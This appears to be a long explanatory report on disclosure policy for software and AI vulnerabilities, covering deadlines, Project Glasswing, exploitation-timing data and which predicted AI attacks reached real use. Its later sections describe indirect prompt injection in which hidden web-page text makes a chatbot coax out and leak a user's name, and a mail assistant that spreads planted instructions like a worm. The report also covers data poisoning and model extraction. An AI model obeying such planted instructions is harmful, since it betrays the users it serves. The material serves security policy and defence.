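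When Swire sent his article to Full Disclosure, a mailing list where people post security flaws, Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity objected that computer security does differ in kind from physical security. He wrote that you know whether someone stole your chair today but may not know whether someone hacked you. If he is right about detection, attackers can exploit a flaw privately for a long time, which strengthens the case for disclosure. Rescorla had assumed that private exploitation usually ends quickly.

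Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many users, when nobody can reach the friendly users without also reaching hostile ones, and when no authority can order users to install a defence. These conditions fit people who download training datasets or open model weights well, but they fit the mail assistant much less well because a single vendor runs it.

In *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (2006), Swire argued that an organisation's incentive to disclose depends on competitive advantage as well as security. A vendor's preference about disclosure is therefore not a reliable guide to what is safe.

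### Whether the lessons of software apply to AI

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics of the decision also drew on ideas from software security. The builders of Grover, a model designed to write fake news, argued that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University built and published a copy of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

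Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides borrowed arguments too freely from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. The case for publishing is weaker when these conditions don't hold. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

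Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI are more like the locks. Criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognizing one another by voice. No one can patch that habit or would want to lose it. Software that detects fake voices might help, but a company would have to monitor its calls to use it, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors.

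They also ask which attackers a publication helps. The most capable would have made the discovery anyway, and the least capable cannot use it, so publication helps those in between most. Releasing code or a trained model also helps less skilled attackers. Overall, they argue tentatively that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They weigh only the effects on security, and say that the other benefits of open science might still justify publication.

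Shevlane and Dafoe's paper concerns people who use AI to attack society, whereas much future threat research concerns people who attack AI systems. There, the weakness is usually in a product that somebody can redesign. The results of their tests, whether a fix exists and how easily it spreads, then vary by attack. Maintainers could stop the attack on image datasets by publishing a fingerprint of each image. The mail assistant follows strangers' instructions because of the way language models read text, but its vendor can remove its ability to send mail. A backdoor in a model that thousands of people have already downloaded is nearly as hard to remove as a master-key system.

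When defenders cannot fix an attack, Carlini thinks researchers should publish sooner, because waiting only lets more people expose themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe see less reason to publish in such cases, because defenders gain little from knowing. The disagreement depends largely on whether potential victims can avoid exposure. An artist can stop using Glaze, and a hospital can decide not to release records under a broken encryption scheme. An employee who gets a call faking the chief executive's voice has no such option, and neither did the students at Berkeley.

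## Who is told, what is released and when

A researcher who decides to disclose a flaw must choose whom to tell, how much to tell them and when. Telling only the vendor gives attackers the least help. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI reports flaws in other people's software privately and usually publishes them only with the vendor's consent. But a vendor can fail to act on a private report, so OpenAI keeps the right to tell others without consent in some circumstances.

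Coordinated disclosure adds a deadline, usually 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, followed a version of this until November 2026. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a vendor released a patch on day 47, the team published the details on day 77, so that users had 30 days to install the patch. If the vendor had no patch by day 90, the team normally published anyway.

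Researchers can also announce that a flaw exists without describing it. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero began naming the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report. Researchers can instead publish the idea but withhold whatever would make it easy to use. Imgrund and colleagues, for example, released their test scripts but no complete attack on an agent. A more cautious option is to share the sensitive material only with people the researcher has vetted. The most open option is full release with code, which lets anyone check the result, test their own systems or attack other people's.

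### Patchability

Carlini chooses among these options mainly by *patchability*, or how far a fix made after discovery can still prevent the harm. A website with an SQL injection flaw is at one end of his spectrum. Once the developers fix the flaw on their own server, nobody can exploit it, so it makes sense to give them time before publishing.

A break in AES, a cipher that protects a vast amount of stored data, is at the other end. Engineers could switch to a new cipher, but anyone who had already downloaded AES-encrypted files could still read them. Waiting would only add victims, so Carlini would publish such a break quickly, perhaps after warning the most prominent targets.

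His own cases fall at various points between these ends:

| Attack | Could a fix still prevent the harm? | Carlini's decision |
|---|---|---|
| University enrolment system | Yes, but nobody was left who could make it | Kept quiet for four years |
| Poisoned image datasets | Yes, for later downloads | Warned the maintainers, then published after they had added checks |
| Extraction of a model's last layer | Yes, by changing the API | Told OpenAI, then published after its fix |
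| Extraction of ChatGPT's training data | Yes, by changing the API | Gave OpenAI 90 days, then published |
| Removal of Glaze's protection | Not for pictures already posted | Sent the developers a draft, but did not wait for a fix |

The ChatGPT case is an exception to his usual practice. He and his colleagues have found several ways to recover private data from trained models, and they generally publish these methods at once. Delaying publication can't protect data in a model that people have already downloaded, and during the delay someone else might train a model on sensitive data and release it. ChatGPT, however, ran on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could still block the attack for everyone.

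A competent developer could have fixed the few common web flaws behind the attack on the enrolment system, but a researcher also has to consider whether anyone will. Carlini adds that no other university was likely to adopt such an old system, so a public warning would not have protected anyone else.

A delay also achieves little when an attack has no potential victims yet. When Carlini began attacking machine-learning models in 2018, hardly anyone was using them, so he and his colleagues notified the models' authors, checked for errors and published. He became more careful once companies had built products on such models. Much research on future threats also begins before an attack has potential victims, but a researcher has to check that this is still true on the day of publication.

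### The dispute over Glaze

Tests of Glaze, the tool meant to protect artists' pictures from imitation by AI models, led to a public quarrel. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested Glaze and similar tools and concluded that they gave only "a false sense of security" because simple, widely available techniques could defeat them. Ben Zhao, whose group built Glaze, criticized Carlini, who co-wrote the paper with three others, on a public chat server with 15,000 members. Carlini replied with an essay on why he attacks systems, arguing that a copier can download protected pictures today, wait for someone to break the protection, and then train a model on them.

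In their written response, Glaze's developers thanked the researchers for testing the tool rigorously and for telling them before publication. They confirmed that the attack removed much of the protection in version 1 and some of it in version 2.0. The attack adds a lot of random noise to a picture, then uses an image generator to fill in what the noise destroyed. This also removes some of the original art, which the developers argued often spoils faces, textured art and high-contrast work. They first tested their own version of the attack, and later acknowledged that the researchers' code produced better pictures.

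The developers mainly objected to the view, which they attributed to the paper, that imperfect protection is worse than none. They pointed out that anti-virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are valuable even though nobody can guarantee that they will keep working. They wrote that artists suffer harm every day and that a tool can help them even if someone eventually breaks it. They expected artists to update the tool and protect their pictures again as needed.

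Carlini is right about old pictures, because protecting a picture again replaces the copy on the artist's website but not the copies that copiers have already saved. The developers are right that a breakable tool can still stop copiers who won't take the trouble to break it. Artists who would post their pictures anyway lose little by using Glaze, but those who post them only because of Glaze may lose a great deal.

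The advance notice was useful even though nobody could repair the old pictures. When the developers responded, they had already made the tool more resistant to the attack, and they released the new version, Glaze 2.1, the same day. Artists could use it on work they had not yet posted.

### Why the software rules fit AI poorly

Lohn and Hoffman (2022) write in *Securing AI*, a Georgetown University policy brief, that software disclosure practices have developed over about 40 years and have often shortened the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. But they warn that vulnerabilities in machine learning are often fundamentally different from those in other software.

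It can be hard to work out who is responsible for a flaw, even in ordinary software. Carlini wrote in 2024 that he had been holding back a flaw in Malaysia's immigration system for months because he couldn't find anyone to report it to. An AI system usually involves more parties. If a mail assistant obeys a stranger's message, the company that trained the model and the company that connected it to the mailbox can each think the other should fix the problem. With a poisoned image dataset, the maintainer publishes the list of images, strangers host them, and a developer who has never spoken to either trains the model.

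One attack may work on several vendors' products. The attack on Glaze also defeated two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. A researcher who tells only one vendor leaves the others unprepared for publication, but telling all of them means that more people have to keep the secret and that the slowest vendor may delay publication. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a process through which model developers would tell one another about significant risks and how to reduce them.

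Flaws in AI systems are also harder to track with public identifiers. With ordinary software, defenders can use a flaw's CVE number to check whether they have the corrected version. A language model's tendency to follow planted instructions may have no corrected version, and a vendor that hosts the model can change it without customers noticing. If such a flaw never receives a number, customers can't look it up, and a second researcher can't easily tell whether someone has already reported it.

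Researchers feared that a company would sue them or close their accounts for testing its model. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked the major developers to promise not to do either to people doing safety research in good faith. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), also led by Longpre, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and protect researchers legally, and a shared system for passing each report to everyone it affects. The shared system would help most with attacks that work on several vendors' models.

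Vendors have adopted parts of this. Anthropic (2024) offered up to $15,000 for a new *universal jailbreak*, a method that consistently gets a model past its safety rules on many subjects. Researchers at first needed an invitation to take part. In its bounty terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. It sets no deadline for giving that permission, although it does set a deadline when it reports flaws to other companies.

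### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from general release and gave it to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, was to give defenders of critical software a head start. They needed one because, as Tom's Hardware reported at the time, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws the model had found.

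Anthropic initially required its partners to keep their findings confidential. Critics said this could leave smaller organisations exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. This concern was reasonable, because a large company could repair its own copy of a shared program but not be allowed to warn others who used it. An Anthropic spokeswoman said that partners had asked for the confidentiality agreements, Tech Brew reported. In May the company changed the terms, and Quartz (2026) reported that partners could share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure norms.

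The head start the restriction gave depends on what other models could already do. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity. According to State of AI, an unsigned, second-hand account, the security firm Aisle reproduced Mythos's discoveries with older public models, and the real advance was in writing exploits without human help. If so, withholding Mythos did more to delay automated exploits than to keep flaws hidden.

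By October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that its partners found between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The figure comes from Anthropic's survey of some of the partners, and the company thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

That month Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access (Help Net Security, *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026). Individual researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities can apply for the lowest level, Defense Access, but only organisations can apply for Red Team Access, which permits simulated attacks. The most permissive level is for a small group authorised to test systems such as power grids, and the US government helps review its applicants.

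Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 at the two lower access levels on ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. It succeeded in 4 of the 50 attempts with Defense Access and in 34 of 50 with Red Team Access. Without either, the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. An independent researcher who wants to demonstrate a complete attack would therefore get little help from this model, even with Anthropic's approval.

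### More reports than maintainers can handle

Anthropic (2026) also searches open-source software for flaws and publishes the totals. By 2 November its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers, more than half of them without that outside review. Maintainers had patched 629 of those reported, or about 12 per cent. Some reports were only days old, so this share should rise, but people now check and repair flaws much more slowly than the models find them.

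For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, or fingerprint, of the details. Nobody can practically reconstruct the details from the hash, but once Anthropic reveals the finding, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the details have not changed. The hash alone does not prove when Anthropic made the discovery, because the listed dates come from its own records.

VulnCheck, a security company, examined the list nearly three weeks after its launch. Ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline but were still not public, and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. VulnCheck correctly doubted that Anthropic would keep to the deadline. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledged that some serious reports were overdue and gave the maintainers of the affected software 30 more days.

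VulnCheck also found the policy's wording contradictory. Anthropic's revised policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, still says the company aims to share details once a patch is out, but also that it will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details". It doesn't explain which details can be shared immediately and which should wait.

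### Shorter deadlines

In the same November post, Anthropic cut its standard delay from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws it reports in January 2027. Three days earlier, Silvanovich (2026) had announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero would publish exactly 90 days after each report, whether or not a patch existed, and would shorten the delay to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

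Both teams argue that someone else is now more likely to find the same flaw during the delay. In Rescorla's inequality, this raises *p* and strengthens the case for disclosure. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but gives no figure. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bounty programme receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. That fits the claim, although more reports overall would also produce more duplicates.

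Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about how soon to publish a flaw's details after it is patched. Silvanovich thinks attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so holding back the details for another 30 days creates "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic still waits 30 days so that users can install the patch. Project Zero ignores severity when setting deadlines for fixes because a serious flaw is no easier to discover than a minor one. Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious flaws, and has a good reason to, because attackers can do more damage with them.

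Vendors told Project Zero that tight deadlines would make them fix its bugs ahead of more severe ones, and that some companies might stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible, so the team decided to shorten the deadline in stages. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who predicted that maintainers would "burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31.

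Her figures are encouraging, but they cover carefully checked reports from one team, and maintainers had patched only about an eighth of what Anthropic sent them. Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports. It also sets no mandatory deadline for unreviewed findings from its free scanning service, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026).

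A 30-day limit suits flaws that a patch can remove. Where a fix requires changing a technical standard, Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable with the vendor. Google's Project Zero made a similar exception for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and withheld the details for 216 days. This was one of 10 extensions in 2,103 cases (Google Project Zero, 2019).

A new class of attack on AI systems will often need such an exception, because vendors may have to redesign their products, and they can't rebuild a mail assistant, for example, in a month. But keeping the attack private for a long time also gives others more time to find it.

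## What publication does to attackers: evidence from software

Disclosure deadlines depend on a guess about how attackers respond when someone publishes a flaw. Ordinary software offers some evidence, because its flaws have public identifiers and dates, and security companies record attacks on many machines.

### Exploit code that comes out before the patch

Kenna Security, which helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, and the research firm Cyentia Institute studied 473 vulnerabilities that became public in 2019 and that attackers exploited. They compared cases where exploit code appeared before the vendor's patch with cases where it appeared afterwards. When the code came first, attackers got an average head start of 47 days, according to Kenna's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020).

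Jay Jacobs, a co-founder of Cyentia, did not think this proved that early publication was harmful. He suggested in Duo's *Public Exploits Give Attackers a Head Start* that some attacks may already have been under way, and that the published code only helped defenders notice them.

Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute tested that explanation in *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, which covers 59,695 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5 per cent of them, attackers exploited 3.7 per cent, and 1.3 per cent fell into both groups. So attackers exploited about 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities that had exploit code and about 2.6 per cent of the rest. The head start had grown to 98 days, partly because the researchers followed the attacks for longer.

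Less than 0.2 per cent of all detections fell on the day security products received a *signature*, the pattern they use to recognise an attack. If Jacobs's explanation were right, detections should have jumped that day. Signatures also tended to arrive later when exploit code preceded the patch. The researchers found no sign that early code made defenders act faster. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix a flaw when the code came first and 53 days when the patch did.

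That left the explanation that published exploit code helps attackers. Exploited vulnerabilities with public code attracted nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations. Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute wrote that they had "ruled out all other hypotheses" for the head start.

This conclusion is too strong, because they counted the head start from the date of the patch. Suppose attackers always begin 100 days after a flaw becomes public. One vendor patches its product on the day the flaw becomes public. Another takes 60 days, and somebody releases exploit code in the meantime. Attacks then begin 100 days after the first patch but only 40 days after the second. The exploit code appears to have given attackers a 60-day head start, although it did not change when they attacked. The second vendor's customers are worse off because the patch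 was slow. Late patches could also explain the slower repairs, since nobody can install a patch before it exists.

### Attacks recorded by decoy servers

In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) used network traffic to determine when attacks occurred. Their system, DScope, keeps about 300 servers running on Amazon's cloud and replaces each with another at a new address after about ten minutes. The servers accept connections, send nothing back and record whatever arrives. Over two years, DScope collected traffic at 5 million addresses.

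The researchers then searched the recordings with detection rules from Cisco. Many of these rules were newer than the traffic, so the search could detect attacks that nobody had known how to recognise at the time. It found 146,000 attempts to exploit 63 newly published vulnerabilities.

In 90 per cent of cases the vulnerability was public before the first recorded attack, but an exploit was public by then in only 39 per cent. In about half of cases, then, attackers started after the announcement without a published exploit. They may have worked one out from the announcement or the patch, or they may have had one already.

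Counting individual attempts gives a very different result, with 95 per cent coming after an exploit was public. A published exploit may well attract many imitators, but attacks on a vulnerability also continue for months or years, so most would come after almost any early date.

One of the 63 vulnerabilities was Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used in many other programs. Public information about the flaw helped attackers even before the official announcement. Pauley and colleagues cite reports of small-scale attacks soon after proposed changes to the code appeared on the project's public GitHub page. Widespread attacks followed the announcement, and within days attackers had developed variants that got past the first detection rules.

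The sample is small and leans towards dangerous flaws, with a median severity score of 9.8 out of 10. It covers only flaws that attackers can exploit over a network, and only attacks on cloud addresses. In this sample, half of the attempts made before a detection rule existed came in the first 30 days after publication, so even a short delay in preparing a defence can leave systems exposed to many of them.

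### What would have happened without publication

Attackers exploit vulnerabilities that have public exploit code about eight times as often as those that don't, but the code may not cause all of that difference. A flaw that gives control of a widely used product attracts both researchers, who write exploit code for it, and attackers, who might have exploited it anyway.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 flaws are attractive. Attackers exploit 30 per cent of the attractive flaws and 1 per cent of the others, regardless of whether code is public. Researchers publish code for half of the attractive flaws and 3 per cent of the others.

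| | Flaws with public code | Of these, exploited | Flaws without public code | Of these, exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 500 | 150 | 500 | 150 |
| Other | 270 | 3 | 8,730 | 87 |
| All | 770 | 153 (20%) | 9,230 | 237 (2.6%) |

Publication has no effect in this example, yet the percentages match the real ones. Publication may still account for part or most of the real gap, but the percentages alone cannot show that it does.

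Some evidence counts against this explanation. When Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute looked only at flaws that let an attacker run programs on a machine remotely, the 15-fold difference in attack activity grew to nearly 30-fold. They also found that attackers paid little attention to official severity scores. So neither the type of flaw nor its score seems to account for the difference, though the popularity of the product and the ease of the attack could.

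Attacks can also lead to exploit code being written. According to Duo, the 2019 study counted attackers' own code as exploit code, along with researchers' proofs of concept and the tests defenders use to check their systems. Some of the code may therefore have existed because attacks had begun or were about to.

To settle the question, researchers would have to compare similar flaws that differ only in whether they were published. They are unlikely to choose at random which flaws to publish, but disclosure deadlines roughly do this by accident. A flaw that a vendor patches on day 89 may be much like one it patches on day 91, but under a strict 90-day deadline, only the second is published before users can patch it.

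### Project Zero's reply

Google Project Zero has made a similar comparison using its own reports. By July 2025 it had published 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities before users had a patch. It says attackers did not reuse these substantially more often than flaws it published after the patch, and concludes that publishing a small number of unfixed flaws has a "neutral short-term effect on attacker capability". It gives no counts of reuse, so outsiders cannot check how large a difference it could have missed.

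The team explains that a modern attack often needs a chain of several exploits, and a typical Project Zero report supplies only one of them. An attacker skilled enough to build the rest could usually have used another flaw instead. Less skilled attackers wait for flaws that are easy to exploit, or for somebody to leak a complete exploit. The team grants that attackers might quickly reuse a complete chain if a researcher released one.

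This is a plausible account of Project Zero's own work, but it doesn't cover publication in general. Many of the vulnerabilities in the Kenna and Cyentia data affect website software, which is known to be easy to exploit. Published code could greatly help attacks on a simple website but have very little effect on attacks on a well-defended phone.

Project Zero also argues that deadlines make vendors write patches sooner. Google's researchers had previously let vendors set the timetable, and many fixes took more than six months. After Project Zero introduced deadlines, one vendor responded 40 per cent faster over a seven-year period, and another released security updates twice as often. Vendors may have improved for other reasons too. The Kenna and Cyentia finding about slow repairs does not contradict Project Zero's argument, because they measured how quickly customers fixed their machines,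 not how quickly vendors produced the fix.

The team also argues that attackers often find the same flaws as researchers. Google (2010) made the same argument years earlier, pointing to a growing number of attacks through flaws that vendors had long known about.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, got rare access to private data on this question. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) describes 207 *zero-day* exploits that a private group collected from 2002 to 2016. Such exploits use vulnerabilities that the vendor has not fixed, usually because it does not know about them. The study calls the group BUSBY and uses it as a stand-in for a state's hackers.

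Ablon and her co-author, Andy Bogart, checked how many of the underlying vulnerabilities had since become public, and used a statistical method that allows for those still secret. On average, a vulnerability stayed secret for 6.9 years. Other people found and disclosed 5.7 per cent of the group's stock in a typical year, 0.87 per cent in a 90-day period and 40 per cent over the full 14 years.

These rates weaken the argument that researchers should publish because somebody else will find the flaw anyway. If the yearly chance is 5.7 per cent, a researcher who keeps a flaw secret for a year has about a 94 per cent chance that nobody else will disclose it. Under the rule for weighing publication, early preparation then has to prevent more of the harm. The RAND Corporation's *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) therefore says that the protection gained by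 disclosing a flaw "may be modest", and that stockpiling may be reasonable for organisations that also want to attack others.

But the study measured how often flaws became public, whereas users are mainly at risk from people who find flaws and keep them secret. Clary (2017) points out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that this could bias the result in either direction. Foreign spies may look for flaws in different places than American spies do, which would make overlap rarer than the study suggests. But attackers can also steal an exploit instead of rediscovering the flaw, as happened when a group called the Shadow Brokers obtained hacking tools from the US National Security Agency.

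The sample is also unusual, because a group that builds exploits for secret use has reason to prefer flaws that others are unlikely to notice. Ablon says the results apply only to similar collections.

Even in this collection, 5.7 per cent probably understates the risk for a new discovery. A quarter of the vulnerabilities became public within about 18 months, or roughly 17 per cent a year. The 5.7 per cent figure is a median over yearly checks of the whole stock, including vulnerabilities that had already stayed hidden for a long time. Some of those made public may also not have been independently discovered, which would explain part of the gap. For a researcher who has just found a flaw, the rate over the first 18 months is more relevant.

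RAND's data also end in 2016, before AI models could search for flaws at scale and before the rise in rediscovery that Google and Anthropic report. The study is good evidence that rediscovery was uncommon for one group's carefully chosen exploits, but it offers little support for keeping an ordinary flaw secret in 2026.

### Time to exploitation in 2025 and 2026

Several companies measure how quickly attackers exploit flaws, and most of the recent figures point to faster attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's security firm Mandiant, reports a mean time to exploit of minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier values. VulnCheck's figures appear in *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*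 (Garrity, 2026). In its *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), the security company Rapid7 counts the days until CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

| Measure | Earlier values | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean days from patch to exploitation (Help Net Security) | 63 in 2018, −1 in 2024 | −7 in 2025 (estimate) |
| Exploited flaws attacked on or before the day of CVE publication (Garrity) | 24% in 2024, 29% in 2025 | 23% in the first half of 2026 |
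| Median days from CVE publication to evidence of exploitation (Garrity) | 120 in 2025 | 80 in the first half of 2026 |
| Median days from publication to CISA's catalogue (Rapid7) | 8.5 in 2024 | 5 in 2025 |

VulnCheck's median of 80 days and Rapid7's of 5 differ largely because they draw on different catalogues. CISA's listing date is a poor guide to when attacks started. For half of the vulnerabilities in both CISA's catalogue and the DScope recordings, Pauley and colleagues saw attacks more than 30 days before CISA listed them. Some of the drop in Rapid7's figure may therefore come from CISA listing vulnerabilities faster.

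Mandiant's negative average is weak evidence of what publication does, because it includes zero-day attacks, in which attackers knew about the flaw before the vendor had fixed it. Attackers who found a flaw themselves learned nothing from its later publication, and publishing it sooner could only have helped defenders.

VulnCheck's counts are more informative because companies and researchers published 45 per cent more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. The number that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication stayed at roughly 200, about the same as in 2024 and 2025. If attackers quickly exploited a fixed share of published flaws, that number should have grown too. Attackers may have limited time and little reason to replace exploits that still work, and many of the additional flaws may be in software that hardly anyone uses. Garrity cautions that evidence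 of exploitation often surfaces late, so the count for 2026 will probably rise.

AI's role in faster attacks is much less clear. Rapid7 says AI and automation helped attackers move faster in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. Kutscher reports malware that queries language models while it runs, but does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. He attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and system failures.

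AI is adding to the supply of exploit code. *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, 2026) counts more than 14,000 exploits for vulnerabilities with 2025 identifiers. Coverage rose 16.5 per cent from the previous year, partly because of AI-generated proofs of concept. Much of that AI-generated code is fake or does not work. This makes older comparisons harder to repeat, because a researcher who counts fake code as a published exploit will underestimate the effect of real code. Attackers had exploited only 1 per cent of the year's vulnerabilities by the end of December. Ransomware gangs also attacked without public code. A third of the 2025 vulnerabilities they are known to have used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

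Garrity traced 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI and confirmed attacks on 14, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the rate for all vulnerabilities in the same period. He concludes that the danger has been overhyped. That is fair so far for flaws found with AI, though many are very recent. His count does not measure how many attackers used AI to write exploits, which matters more for decisions about publication. If a model can turn a short announcement into a working attack, withholding a researcher's code will protect users for less time than it used to.

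### Attack classes with no patch and no users

The measurements in days do not carry over to a class of attack that has no patch. The head starts of 47 and 98 days are measured from a patch, and most of the other figures are measured from the publication of a flaw in a product already in use. If a researcher describes an attack on a product that nobody has bought yet, attackers have no targets during the first 30 days, when software users were most exposed in the DScope study. The danger comes after launch, and its size depends on whether developers have changed the design by then.

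Withholding exploit code is still sensible, but it will protect some AI systems better than others. Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute note that attackers can exploit many vulnerabilities, such as SQL injection flaws, without published code. The attack on the mail assistant doesn't need published code either, because anyone who understands the idea can write a hostile instruction in plain English. Poisoning a training dataset takes far more work after reading the paper, so withholding the tools would slow attackers down more.

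RAND's low rediscovery rate is weak evidence about whole attack classes, because Ablon and Bogart counted particular flaws in particular programs. People have more chances to discover a class, since they can find it through any system that shares the weakness. For example, two teams independently found the attack on a language model's last layer. One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it is a reason not to assume that a new class will stay secret for years.

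Project Zero's argument about substitutes is also weaker for a new class. A skilled attacker who misses one browser flaw can usually find another of the same kind, so publishing one flaw helps attackers little. The first paper on a new class may give attackers a method they did not have. They may still prefer an older way to the same goal, such as stealing the victim's password. But if they adopt the new method and no patch exists, the exposure lasts until developers redesign the product or people stop using it.

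## Which predicted attacks on AI systems have reached real use

Attackers have used several of the attacks that researchers predicted against AI systems, mostly in cruder forms than the researchers demonstrated. The number depends on whether failed attempts are included, such as a planted hostile instruction that no model reads, or that a model reads and ignores. Under CISA's rule for software, a failed attempt counts as use in the wild, but it is not evidence of harm.

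MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps a public catalogue called ATLAS of techniques for attacking AI systems, and gives each technique one of three maturity labels. A technique is *feasible* if researchers have made it work in an academic setting, *demonstrated* if a red team or similar testers have made it work on a realistic AI system, and *realized* if a threat actor has used it in a real incident. By these definitions, the theft of a model's last layer was demonstrated but not realized, because OpenAI had agreed to the test.

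The labels distinguish conference demonstrations from crimes. But defenders can't tell from "realized" when attackers began using a technique, how often they use it or whether it works for them. The table below gives dates and outcomes. Attackers may have started before the first documented use, so the actual lag before real use may be shorter than these dates imply.

| Attack | First publication | Documented real use | Lag | Outcome |
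|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion by public-key encryption | 1996 | 2006, common after 2013 | 10 years, or 17 to common use | Large and repeated losses |
| Poisoning a spam filter's training data | 2006 | By late 2017 | About 11 years | Repeated attempts |
| Adversarial examples made by tiny changes to an image | 2013 | Few confirmed cases | Still open after 13 years | Mostly demonstrations |
| Copying a model by training on its answers | 2016 | Alleged in January 2025 | About 8 years | Hard for outsiders to verify |
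| Indirect prompt injection to win a favourable judgment | February 2023 | By August 2024 | At most 18 months | Many attempts, effects mostly unknown |
| Indirect prompt injection to pass a scam through AI advertisement review | February 2023 | December 2025 | 2 years 10 months | No confirmed success |
| Indirect prompt injection to make a coding agent install malware | February 2023 | By October 2026 | At most 3 years 8 months | Security software stopped the known attempt |
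| Ransomware run by a language model | August 2025 | June 2026 | About 10 months | Real operation, with human help |

Marco Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley described data poisoning in 2006. Elie Bursztein, a security researcher at Google, wrote in 2018 that spammers had recently made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate mail. Attackers can tamper with user reports much more easily than with a language model's training text, so the Gmail case is little evidence of how soon they will poison a language model.

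Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that customers could copy commercial models by querying them. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained a model on the answers of OpenAI's models, but it did not publish the evidence at the time. If the accusation is right, DeepSeek imitated OpenAI's models, whereas much of the research had tried to recover a model's exact parameters.

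### Indirect prompt injection, from the first papers to the first users

Prompt injection began as something a user typed. In September 2022, Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples in which a user's text made OpenAI's GPT-3 ignore a developer's instructions. Simon Willison soon named the attack after SQL injection. Two months later, in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro tested two versions, one that gave the model a new goal and another that made it reveal its hidden instructions. In both, the attacker was the user and the likely victim was the developer.

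Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and colleagues described the indirect version in *Not What You've Signed Up For* in February 2023. In one test they hid text in a web page and opened the page beside Microsoft's Bing Chat. The chatbot then tried to coax out the user's name and pass it to the attacker through a link. In another test, a mock email assistant forwarded the planted instruction to the user's contacts, as a worm would.

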